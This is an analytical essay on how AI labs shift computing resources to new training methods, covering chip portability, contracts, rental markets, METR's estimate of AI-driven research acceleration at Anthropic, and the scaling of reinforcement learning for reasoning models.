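Once managers agree, stopping the old work is the quickest step. Engineers can halt a training run at a checkpoint and resume it later, which takes little time with good software. The interruptions to Meta's largest Llama 3 run, described earlier, took up at most about 17 minutes each on average, including any work lost since the last checkpoint. Loading a different job onto the same machines shouldn't take much longer if its code already runs on them.

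AI code gets much of its speed from routines that engineers write for one family of chips, and those routines may run slowly or not at all on another. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but failed to complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, and the trouble delayed the model by months.

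Anthropic has worked harder than most labs to avoid this problem. In an interview summarized in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, discussed the software that assigns the company's work to different chips and can shift compute between developing models, speeding up the staff's own work and serving customers. Anthropic also builds its own compilers, which translate code into instructions for each chip. The effort began with the third generation of Google's TPU chips, when people called the plan crazy.

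This software can move an existing workload between chips, but it may not help a new method right away. If the method relies on an operation that nobody has written for Amazon's Trainium chips, engineers have to write and tune it before the Trainium half of a mixed fleet is useful. A sensible discoverer would start on one chip family and port the method later, which limits the first large run to part of the lab's chips.

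#### Serving clusters and distant sites

Chips that serve customers may lack the network that a training run needs. A rack of 72 chips can answer requests without exchanging data with other racks, so a company building a cluster only for inference can save money on the connections between racks. Cheaper connections would slow every step of a large training run. To make the cluster suitable for training, the owner would have to install new network equipment, which probably takes months.

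Compute is easier to move to methods that don't need a large synchronized run. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text, which serving clusters do well. A lab with a better reinforcement learning method could move text generation to serving chips within hours and keep the weight updates on a training cluster. The same goes for generating synthetic data and running many small experiments.

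Distance between sites causes a similar problem. Suppose a lab splits a training run the size of Llama 3's between two sites connected by a link that carries one terabit per second. After each step, the sites must exchange adjustments for all 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that is 810 gigabytes, which takes 6.5 seconds to send. A step on 16,384 GPUs takes about 6 seconds, so if the chips stand idle during the exchange, the run goes at roughly half its normal speed.

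Engineers can reduce communication delays between data centers by using faster links, sending data during the next calculation, or exchanging results less often. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, but it owned the network between them and had prepared for the task. xAI couldn't do the same with Colossus 1.

### Promises to customers and landlords

A lab can stop serving free users or tighten the limits on flat-rate subscriptions within a day, though this would annoy users. Business customers often have firmer claims to compute. When OpenAI launched Scale Tier in 2024, for example, it sold customers a fixed number of tokens per minute on one version of a model for at least 30 days at a time. It also promised 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of outage in a month.

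Withdrawing an old model also frees chips, but customers build products around particular models and need time to switch. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A lab that follows such rules can still take chips from customers quickly by starting with those who have no guarantee. It has to wait one or two months only if it wants more chips than that.

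Some long-term supplier contracts also restrict how a lab can use its compute by tying the lab to one kind of chip. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments, nearly half of the total, depend on TPUs. If a new method ran only on Nvidia chips, Anthropic would have to port it to TPUs or leave much of its future capacity on older methods.

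Smaller developers have fewer ways around these obstacles. 华尔街见闻 reports that cloud providers, which once rented GPUs by the hour, now ask AI startups to sign for several years and pay up to 30% in advance. A startup that discovers a promising method may need a new investor before it can get the chips.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If transferring compute were a serious problem at frontier labs, research there should be running short of it now that AI assistants let people test ideas faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside look at this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

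METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck, in experiment compute or elsewhere, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

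Outsiders can't check this last claim. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

A lab whose chip fleet grows severalfold in a year can expand its research without reassigning many existing chips. Research compute can therefore be plentiful over the year as a whole even if a particular team waits six weeks for its share.

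### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, and Tadepalli argues that research compute is a different matter. The model introduced earlier gives research labor an exponent of 0.55 and research compute an exponent of 0.45. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, a lab that can get more chips at a constant price should use *K* times as much research compute too. Progress rises by

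*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*,

and on a logarithmic scale 55% of the gain comes from labor and 45% from compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the result. Tadepalli splits METR's 80% in those proportions, so that AI gets 44% of the acceleration and compute gets 36%. The other 20% remains unexplained.

By this reasoning, a lab can double its rate of progress by doubling both its researchers' productivity and its research compute. If research compute doesn't rise, the researchers have to become about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also assumes fixed research compute but arrives at a larger number. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons that capability comes from growth in training compute as well as better methods, so methods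 would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, labor has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

If the staff are right, research compute can't have grown as much as labor, because a twelvefold increase in both would have sped up progress far more than METR measured. But people often overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the self-reports are weak evidence either way. Staff also told METR that compute was limiting their work. One researcher, quoted by Tadepalli, described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

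#### Could Anthropic have been slow to move compute?

Tadepalli considers the possibility that Anthropic couldn't adjust in time. Suppose it raised research compute only by a factor of *K*^*s*, where *s* = 1 is the full adjustment and *s* = 0 is none. AI's share of the gain is then

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45*s*).

The share is 55% with the full adjustment and 71% with half of it. It reaches 80% only if *s* is about 0.31, meaning that after a year Anthropic had made less than a third of the adjustment that would have been worthwhile. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe and would be "shocked" if frontier labs didn't obsess over allocating compute every month.

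The ChinaTalk commenter and Tadepalli could both be right. A budget fixed for a month or a quarter prevents a team from getting more chips next week, but a company can change its allocation completely over a year of such reviews. The discoverer of a new method may therefore face the delay the commenter describes, even if Tadepalli is right about the year.

The assumption of a constant price is weaker, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Extra research compute comes from the market or from the lab's other work, and both become more expensive as a lab takes more. Barlark reports that AI's share would reach 80% if the cost of the last chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Market prices haven't risen that steeply. 华尔街见闻 cites figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis showing that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in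 March 2026. However, Anthropic later paid well above its long-term rates for chips at short notice, and nobody has published what it gave up internally.

The result also depends on the exponents. AI would deserve most of the credit if labor mattered far more than compute, say with a split of 90 to 10. Tadepalli objects that in this kind of model companies should spend on each input in proportion to its exponent, and labs spend more on research compute than on staff. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves labor out and makes the rate of algorithmic progress proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*, where *A* is the current level of algorithms and *E* is experiment compute. In that model, AI assistants can't speed up research at all unless the lab also gives them more chips. The true split is probably between these two extremes, but no experiment has measured it.

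Tadepalli and METR may disagree less than the percentages suggest. Tadepalli allows that METR might have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute, on the grounds that the compute was worth buying only because AI had produced more ideas to test. In that case, both accept that research compute grew but differ over how to assign credit.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that its research compute grew unusually fast. Its annual rate of spending on research compute was nearly five times as high in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. The midpoints of those periods are nine months apart. In that time, spending would have grown less than threefold at the fourfold yearly rate that Josh You finds for Anthropic's compute spending as a whole. In Tadepalli's model, the extra growth accounts for about a third of a doubling in progress, close to the 36% that Tadepalli assigns to compute. This check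 is rough because both spending figures are uncertain and prices changed between the two periods.

Most of those extra research chips must have been new to the company, because its total spending grew so much. Its shortage of compute for customers in the same months is a better test of how freely existing chips move. AI Productivity's *Anthropic CEO: 80x Q1 Growth Explains Claude's Compute Problems* reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic had planned for roughly tenfold growth and got 80-fold, annualized, in the first quarter of 2026. The company ran short of compute to serve its users, although research took most of its compute spending. In May it rented some 220,000 GPUs from SpaceX and raised the limits on its coding tool. Anthropic had software that could move compute between research and serving users, but it still relieved the shortage with rented chips. It may have done so simply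 because it valued its research more.

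## When spare capacity exists

A lab can run a new method without stopping its other work if it uses newly delivered chips, idle chips, or chips rented from another company. There can be many such chips, but someone usually has a claim on them already.

### New deliveries

A fleet that triples in a year grows by about 9.6% a month. A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, would add about 167,000 in a month, five times as many chips as Meta used to train Behemoth. If a lab gave a whole month's new chips to a training method with a multiplier of 3, those chips would do the work of about 500,000 using the old method.

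Real deliveries are less even, because chips can't run until a building and its power supply are ready. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's dealings with Anthropic. Elon Musk, its chief executive, expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year, an increase of 47–76% in one quarter. A discovery made just before a big site opens could therefore use far more new chips than one made just after.

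Most of these chips have a planned use before anyone switches them on. The consulting firm BCG reports that only 1% of data center space is vacant and that customers have committed to about 92% of new capacity before it is built. A lab likewise orders chips it expects to need for a particular model or for customers, and its researchers plan experiments around the delivery date. If managers give the chips to a new method instead, they give up the planned work, which may be worth as much as anything the lab is already running.

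Assigning newly delivered chips to a new method causes less disruption than redirecting chips already in use. Nobody has to halt a job or cut off a customer, and a team probably objects less to losing chips it was promised than chips it is using. But managers have to act quickly, because queued jobs soon fill the new machines once they are running. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to put delivered hardware into service in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

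The lab can't get many more chips quickly. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to expand at different levels of investment.

| How a lab gets more compute | Investment | Typical lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
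| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait. Some of the delay comes from suppliers further up the chain. Chip factories, for example, wait 12 to 18 months for their machines. Money and determination can shorten the wait, as when xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, but even that is longer than many training runs.

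The first row of the table applies only when chips are available on the market. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100 rentals without a long contract as sold out in February, March and April 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, which SemiAnalysis published that spring, compares renting a cluster to buying drugs.

For at least the first half year, a discovery mostly changes how a lab uses the chips it receives, because the number that arrive depends on orders it placed earlier.

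### Gaps, quiet hours and cheaper models

When a training run ends, its chips are free until the next run is ready. If the run takes a share *r* of the fleet and lasts *L* months, and the gap lasts *g* months, the idle share of the fleet's time is

*r* × *g* / (*L* + *g*).

If training runs last three months with one-month gaps between them, a startup that trains on 80% of its chips leaves 20% of its yearly capacity idle. For a large lab that trains on 10% of its chips, the figure is 2.5%, and the lab can fill most of that with experiments. The gap is still the best time for a new training method to arrive, because the lab has no run to abandon. The next run will need the idle chips, but the new method would improve that run.

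Inference leaves a different kind of slack, because customer demand varies during the day. Suppose that half of a lab's 1,000 units of compute serve customers, and that demand falls to half its peak for eight hours each night. Then 250 units are free for a third of the day, which is as much compute as about 83 units running around the clock. That is close to the 100 units used by the lab's main training run in the earlier illustration. But the chips have to go back to serving customers every morning, so they mainly suit short, independent jobs such as generating text for reinforcement learning.

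Labs also have an incentive to sell compute during quiet hours. BCG expects prices for AI models to start moving with demand, as wholesale electricity prices do, so that a company could run a large summarizing job overnight at a discount. Anthropic already counts peak-time use more heavily against subscribers' usage limits, which encourages them to shift work to quieter times. If such schemes move more use into quiet hours, less compute will be left for research during those hours.

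Cancelled projects also free chips, and the discoverer's managers can reassign their quota the same day. Nobody outside the labs knows how much compute this frees, and the discoverer has to compete for it with every team in the queue.

A lab can free a larger amount of compute by finding a way to run its models with less. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on inference in the first half of 2026. It would have spent $9.8 billion if inference had cost as much per dollar of revenue as it did in 2025. The $7.4 billion difference is about three quarters of what the company spent on research compute in those months. Some of the difference may come from higher prices or different customers rather than more efficient models.

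Whether a cheaper model frees any chips depends on how customers respond. Suppose that the compute per token and the price both fall by a factor of *k*, and use rises by *k*^*ε*. The compute needed to serve customers then changes by a factor of

*k*^(*ε* − 1).

If the compute needed per request halves and *ε* is 0.5, the lab needs 29% less compute in total. If *ε* is 1, extra demand takes up the whole saving. If *ε* is 1.5, the lab needs 41% more compute than before. At a lab that has been turning customers away, use will jump as soon as there is room for them, even without a price cut.

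Some recent evidence supports a low *ε*. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenRouter and Ramp, two companies that track AI purchases, have seen total spending stall, partly because prices keep falling and use hasn't risen enough to offset the drop. If that continues while fleets grow, labs will have more spare serving capacity than they did in the spring.

### The rental market

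By late 2026 some companies had more chips than they needed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from November, described a "sudden overhang of supply". The following week, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said AI startups were quietly looking for customers to rent their servers. As Faisal summarizes the reporting, these startups had signed long contracts to secure scarce chips, and they keep paying after a training run ends. One well-known startup was reselling compute even though its AI business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. Rates on some long leases had fallen by 30–40% within a few weeks.

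SpaceX also cut its prices. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese summary of a SemiAnalysis note to clients, reports cuts of up to about 35% for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. It also reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s but have more memory. SpaceX is offering these to new tenants from early 2027 at about 23% below the going rate.

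Prices were still much higher than in the spring. The next table adds figures from BCG and from the investor Tunguz, who tracks the B200, a Blackwell chip.

| Date | Chip | Rent per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | H100 | $1.96 | BCG |
| March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 | Tunguz |
| April 2026 | H100 | $2.64 | BCG |
| Six weeks after the March figure | B200 | $4.95 | Tunguz |
| November 2026 | H200, going rate | about $6.50 | calculated from 钛媒体 |
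| Early 2027 | H200, SpaceX's offer | about $5 | 钛媒体 |
| November 2026, before the cut | small Blackwell clusters, SpaceX | $15–15.50 | 钛媒体 |
| November 2026, after the cut | small Blackwell clusters, SpaceX | $10–12 | 钛媒体 |

These prices are for different chips and contract lengths and were measured in different ways, so only large gaps between them mean much. Even so, an H200 cost more in November than the newer, faster B200 had in April.

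Faisal adds that several price indexes held fairly steady through the recent upheaval. This is only weak evidence against a surplus, because the indexes mostly cover specialist rental firms. Prices can also stay steady during a shortage. SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100 was $2.82 in January 2026 and $2.83 in February, the month when on-demand chips sold out.

#### Why companies rent too much on purpose

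BCG points out that a company may prefer idle chips to the risk of having too few for its next model. A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a long contract costs $2.50 per chip-hour and the same chip at short notice costs $6.50. A company that isn't sure of its needs should add one more chip to the contract as long as the expected saving exceeds the cost. If *p* is the chance that the chip has no work, the condition is

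(1 − *p*) × $6.50 > $2.50, or *p* < 0.62.

The company should keep adding chips until the last one is idle 62% of the time. If it can resell idle hours for $2 each, it should keep adding them until the last one is idle 89% of the time. A resale market therefore encourages companies to reserve more chips and makes the surplus easier for others to use.

### What Anthropic's filing says

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares gives actual amounts for both kinds of contract. According to the November 10 version, covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

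Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), reporting on the previous version, notes that $213.8 billion of the commitments, about a quarter of the total, depends on conditions or can be cancelled. Anthropic can therefore still adjust its later capacity if its needs change.

*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs reached 58% of revenue in the third quarter, which works out to $9.8 billion. Its commitments for the coming year average $17.7 billion a quarter, 1.8 times as much, so a large increase in its compute is already under contract. A researcher there who finds a better method in 2027 will be competing for chips that the company agreed to pay for in 2026.

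Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results* (2026) links Anthropic's $5 billion in third-quarter spending on short-term compute to a scheduling problem in which customers can be ready to use a model before the company's cheaper long-term capacity arrives.

Anthropic could also afford to rent compute for a new method at short-term prices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion. Renting 100,000 H200s for three months at $6.50 an hour each would cost $1.4 billion, about 1% of that. Finding that many in one place, with a network suitable for training, would be much harder than paying for them.

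### Using a rival's chips

In May 2026, Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data center from SpaceX, a competitor. In a filing quoted in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), SpaceX describes the arrangement as a way to earn money from idle capacity.

The deal shows how quickly a lab can add compute that somebody has already built. Anthropic announced it on May 6 and took on capacity during May and June, while a new site of that size would normally take a year or more to build. By mid-June the agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs across two sites for $1.25 billion a month, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour.

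The arrangement has since grown. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told regulators. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The monthly cost will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

Under the June terms, either company could give 90 days' notice to leave after an initial three months. Under the October terms, neither can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. If SpaceX's researchers made a discovery in December 2026, they couldn't get the first group of chips back before April, or the second before late May. SpaceX would then give up about $37 billion a year in rent.

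Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or its own models if the agreements ended. In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but that the opposite was more likely.

The notice period lets SpaceX take back its chips, which makes Anthropic's access to them less secure. If Anthropic used the rented chips for a method that threatened SpaceX's business, SpaceX could cancel once the fixed period ended. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The estimate covers spare capacity elsewhere, changes to systems and slower service. The deal has grown since that estimate, so the cost would probably be higher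 now.

### Surplus at some firms, shortage at others

Anthropic can give back 50,000 H200s while paying extra for short-term compute because chips are not interchangeable, and it may want newer ones. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic recently took over other capacity that SpaceX had bought and didn't need, presumably at a large discount.

The size and wiring of a cluster also matter. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), Musk says rents for large clusters with fast connections are rising sharply. Prices are falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that don't need such connections. Customers who want at least 1,024 GPUs still can't find enough, even at a premium. The two size ranges overlap, which suggests the network matters more than the number of chips. Musk has large clusters to rent out, so other providers' prices would be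 better evidence, but his claim fits what brokers report about startups with small surpluses.

Timing explains part of the rest, because a company that needs chips this month can't use a lease that starts in the spring. When long-term rents fall and short-term rents stay high, as in late 2026, the most likely reason is that people expect plenty of chips later but can't get enough now.

Spare compute is also hard to resell. BCG notes that a company with unused hours can often sell them only to the firm it rented them from. A buyer has to check each cluster's chip type, network, storage and location, and moving a large data set to a distant site can cost more than the cheaper rent saves. Marketplaces such as SF Compute have tried to make resale easier.

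Parekh argues that new export controls limiting Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers may free some of those chips for American labs, at least for a while.

Spare capacity helps someone who discovers a new method most with early tests, text generation and serving a small model. A large synchronized run needs a type of cluster that is still scarce.

### The rest of the world's AI chips

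The five best-supplied labs had about 6 million of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, leaving about 10 million elsewhere. Meta's recommendation systems used roughly 1 million of these. Epoch AI points out that such systems are now large neural networks of the same general type as language models. Google operated about 1.9 million outside DeepMind and rented some of them to cloud customers, including Anthropic. Smaller developers and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics used much of the remainder.

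A discoverer at Meta or Google has an advantage because the chief executive can order chips moved from recommendation systems to the AI lab without asking an outside supplier. Meta would lose some advertising revenue, but it has already shown that it will shift priorities. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised recruits to its new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Google can't take back chips as freely from its cloud customers because they have contracts.

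A lab without spare capacity has to bid for chips that others are using. Suppose it wants 500,000 of the 10 million chips, and that a 1% rise in rent makes the present users cut back by about 0.5%. If all of them could give up chips at any time, they would need to use 5% fewer, and rents would rise by about 11%. But if contracts last two and a half years on average and end at different times, only a tenth of the chips, or 1 million, are up for renewal in any quarter. To get 500,000 chips in one quarter, the lab would need half of those, and if users respond to rent in the same way, the rent on them would have to quadruple.

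These numbers are illustrative, and tenants could sublet before their contracts end. Still, the B200's price doubled in six weeks, which shows how far prices can move when many buyers want the few chips on offer. Tunguz found that the price tended to jump around the release of major models.

A successful method may also free up chips that the lab can rent without outbidding other buyers. If the method produces a much better or cheaper model, customers of smaller developers will switch to it. Those developers will still have bills to pay, so they will want to rent out their idle chips. This takes months, however, and can begin only after the lab has trained the model and found enough compute to serve the first customers.

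### A discoverer outside the large labs

Suppose an independent researcher, or one at a small startup, finds a training method with a multiplier of 3. The researcher has no fleet of chips to redirect, so they have to rent chips, raise money for more, or take the idea to someone who has them.

Rented GPUs are enough for a convincing test of the new method. Cloud companies have typically let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand GPUs within days, for weeks or months. At 30% utilization, 1,000 H200s would do about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days, which would cost $9.4 million at $6.50 per GPU-hour. The old method would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match this run, nearly a quarter of a plausible estimate of GPT-4o's training compute. GPT-4o was a frontier model in 2024, but a run of this size would not produce a frontier model now.

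With a multiplier of 3, matching a run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days takes 72 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips for 60 days. SpaceX is offering an H200 cluster of about that size. At $5 per chip-hour, two months would cost $360 million, but a provider would probably want a much longer commitment. Three years would cost $6.6 billion, and a 30% advance payment would come to nearly $2 billion.

Investors have put such sums into AI companies, but mostly into established ones. Even OpenAI has had trouble closing its latest funding round after lowering the target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Faisal cites. A founder with one good test would more likely raise enough for the next test, train a somewhat larger model, and then raise more. Each round takes weeks or months, and every investor and engineer who learns the method can pass it on.

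Selling the method to a large lab could be quicker. OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs in 2024, so a method that cut their cost to a third would have saved it about $320 million that year. The method is worth little to someone with no chips. But the lab can't judge the method without seeing it, and once it has seen it, it may not need to pay. A finished model trained unusually cheaply is some proof, since the researcher can let the lab test the model without explaining the method. The lab might also hire the researcher or buy the startup, which would avoid part of the problem.

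A company with many idle chips and weaker methods may be a better partner than the lab with the best models, because it gives up less by trying something new and has more to gain. SpaceX was close to this position in the spring of 2026, when it had a data center that it couldn't use well itself. By December it had rented much of its capacity to Anthropic, though it still had its own growing fleet of chips.

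The researcher could also publish the method. Every lab could then test it at once, so it could run on more chips than under the other options, but the researcher would have no lead over any lab. Each lab would still have to decide which of its own jobs to stop.

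## Cases in which labs moved compute

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models is the best-documented case of a lab finding a much better method and giving it more and more compute. Most of the other known cases were changes of priority, in which a lab borrowed chips from research for a popular product, closed a product, or stopped training for safety reasons. Nearly all of them happened at OpenAI, so they may not be typical of other labs.

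### Reinforcement learning for reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. After pretraining o1, OpenAI had it attempt difficult problems and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct solutions. Mathematics and programming suit this training best because a computer can check the answers.

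The method behind reasoning models justified more compute because it had produced large gains with little. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect. It fits a curve to the pretraining compute and test scores of OpenAI's models, and finds that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

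A compute multiplier of about 10 is very large, but about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement. The estimates also include the benefit of letting a model think for longer, which accounted for roughly half of Claude's gain on a logarithmic scale and requires extra compute on every request. The method therefore took little compute to train but a lot to serve. In Epoch AI's test runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

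#### A small start

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute o1's reinforcement learning used, but it was probably little enough to come out of an experiment budget. The best guide is DeepSeek's R1, which has very similar test scores. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. That reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, while leading labs often spent tens of millions pretraining a single model, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*.

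Other developers used even less. Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for six days. That was under 1% of the pretraining compute of the Llama model Nvidia had started from. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was under 0.01%. But both companies had first trained their models on examples of reasoning written by other models, so these figures are weaker evidence of how much compute the first lab to develop a method needs.

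Even if o1's reinforcement learning cost ten times as much as R1's, that was only 0.2% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute. The experiments before it may well have cost far more, because researchers had to find out which problems and scoring methods worked. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, so the research took much longer than it would have taken to get the chips for a run of this size.

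#### Tenfold growth, and why it had to slow

OpenAI released o3 four months after the full version of o1, reportedly with ten times as much training compute. The figure comes from a chart in OpenAI's o3 announcement that plots scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, against compute. The presenters didn't explain what the compute covered, but Epoch AI concludes that it was almost certainly reinforcement learning alone. The chart includes an early version of o1 that had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%, which would be unlikely if that amount had included pretraining. The inference is convincing, but the chart gives only the ratio between the two models' compute, not the absolute amount for either.

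Other companies were also expanding reinforcement learning. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions. In July xAI announced that it had used its 200,000-GPU cluster to train Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale".

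Growth this fast can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up much of the training budget. Suppose it makes up a share *s* of a model's training compute, and the lab multiplies it by *g* without changing pretraining. The total then grows by a factor of

1 + *s*(*g* − 1).

The next table starts with 1 unit of compute for reinforcement learning and 99 for pretraining, which is close to the usual ratio of post-training to pretraining before reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fourfold a year, and the last column shows how long each step would take at that rate.

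| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Share of the total | Growth in the total | Time needed at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | | |
| 10 | 109 | 9% | 1.09-fold | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 199 | 50% | 1.8-fold | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 91% | 5.5-fold | 15 months |

Raising reinforcement learning compute from 1 unit to 10 adds very little to a lab's total compute use. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes more than a year of growth in the lab's whole compute budget. Cutting pretraining wouldn't avoid this, because dropping it completely would only double the compute for reinforcement learning. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that labs could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, and judged that such rates probably couldn't last much more than another year.

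Reinforcement learning may also bring small gains for the compute it uses. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses test scores from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from longer reasoning. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically took 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Ord thinks labs could make increases of that size only because they started from so little, and expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which makes each answer more expensive to produce.

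At first OpenAI gave up very little for the new method, perhaps a few other experiments. Later the shift slowed growth in pretraining. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, partly because labs were putting their limited training compute into reinforcement learning.

A researcher whose discovery needs as little compute as this one could get large gains without asking the lab to stop anything important. But rivals with few chips can also copy such a method. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first introduced o1.

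### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

By early 2025, OpenAI could improve its models by pretraining a larger one or by giving a smaller one more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, released that February, was a very large pretrained model. GPT-5 followed in August and very likely used less training compute, although every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers an explanation.

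Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Under the old approach, a lab might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the stages after it. With the techniques behind reasoning models, the same $2 million could bring a model to the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninth. (GPT-4.5 itself probably cost more than this. Epoch AI expected its cost to be slightly below that of xAI's Grok 4, which was around $500 million.)

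Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time to spend the full $202 million on such an effective method, though doing so might have produced a far better model. Reinforcement learning needs many good training problems, which take time to design and collect. The lab also has to test which techniques work, and these tests are slower and more expensive on a large model, because the model has to work through every problem. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. So OpenAI trained a smaller model as far as its data and experiments allowed, and released it.

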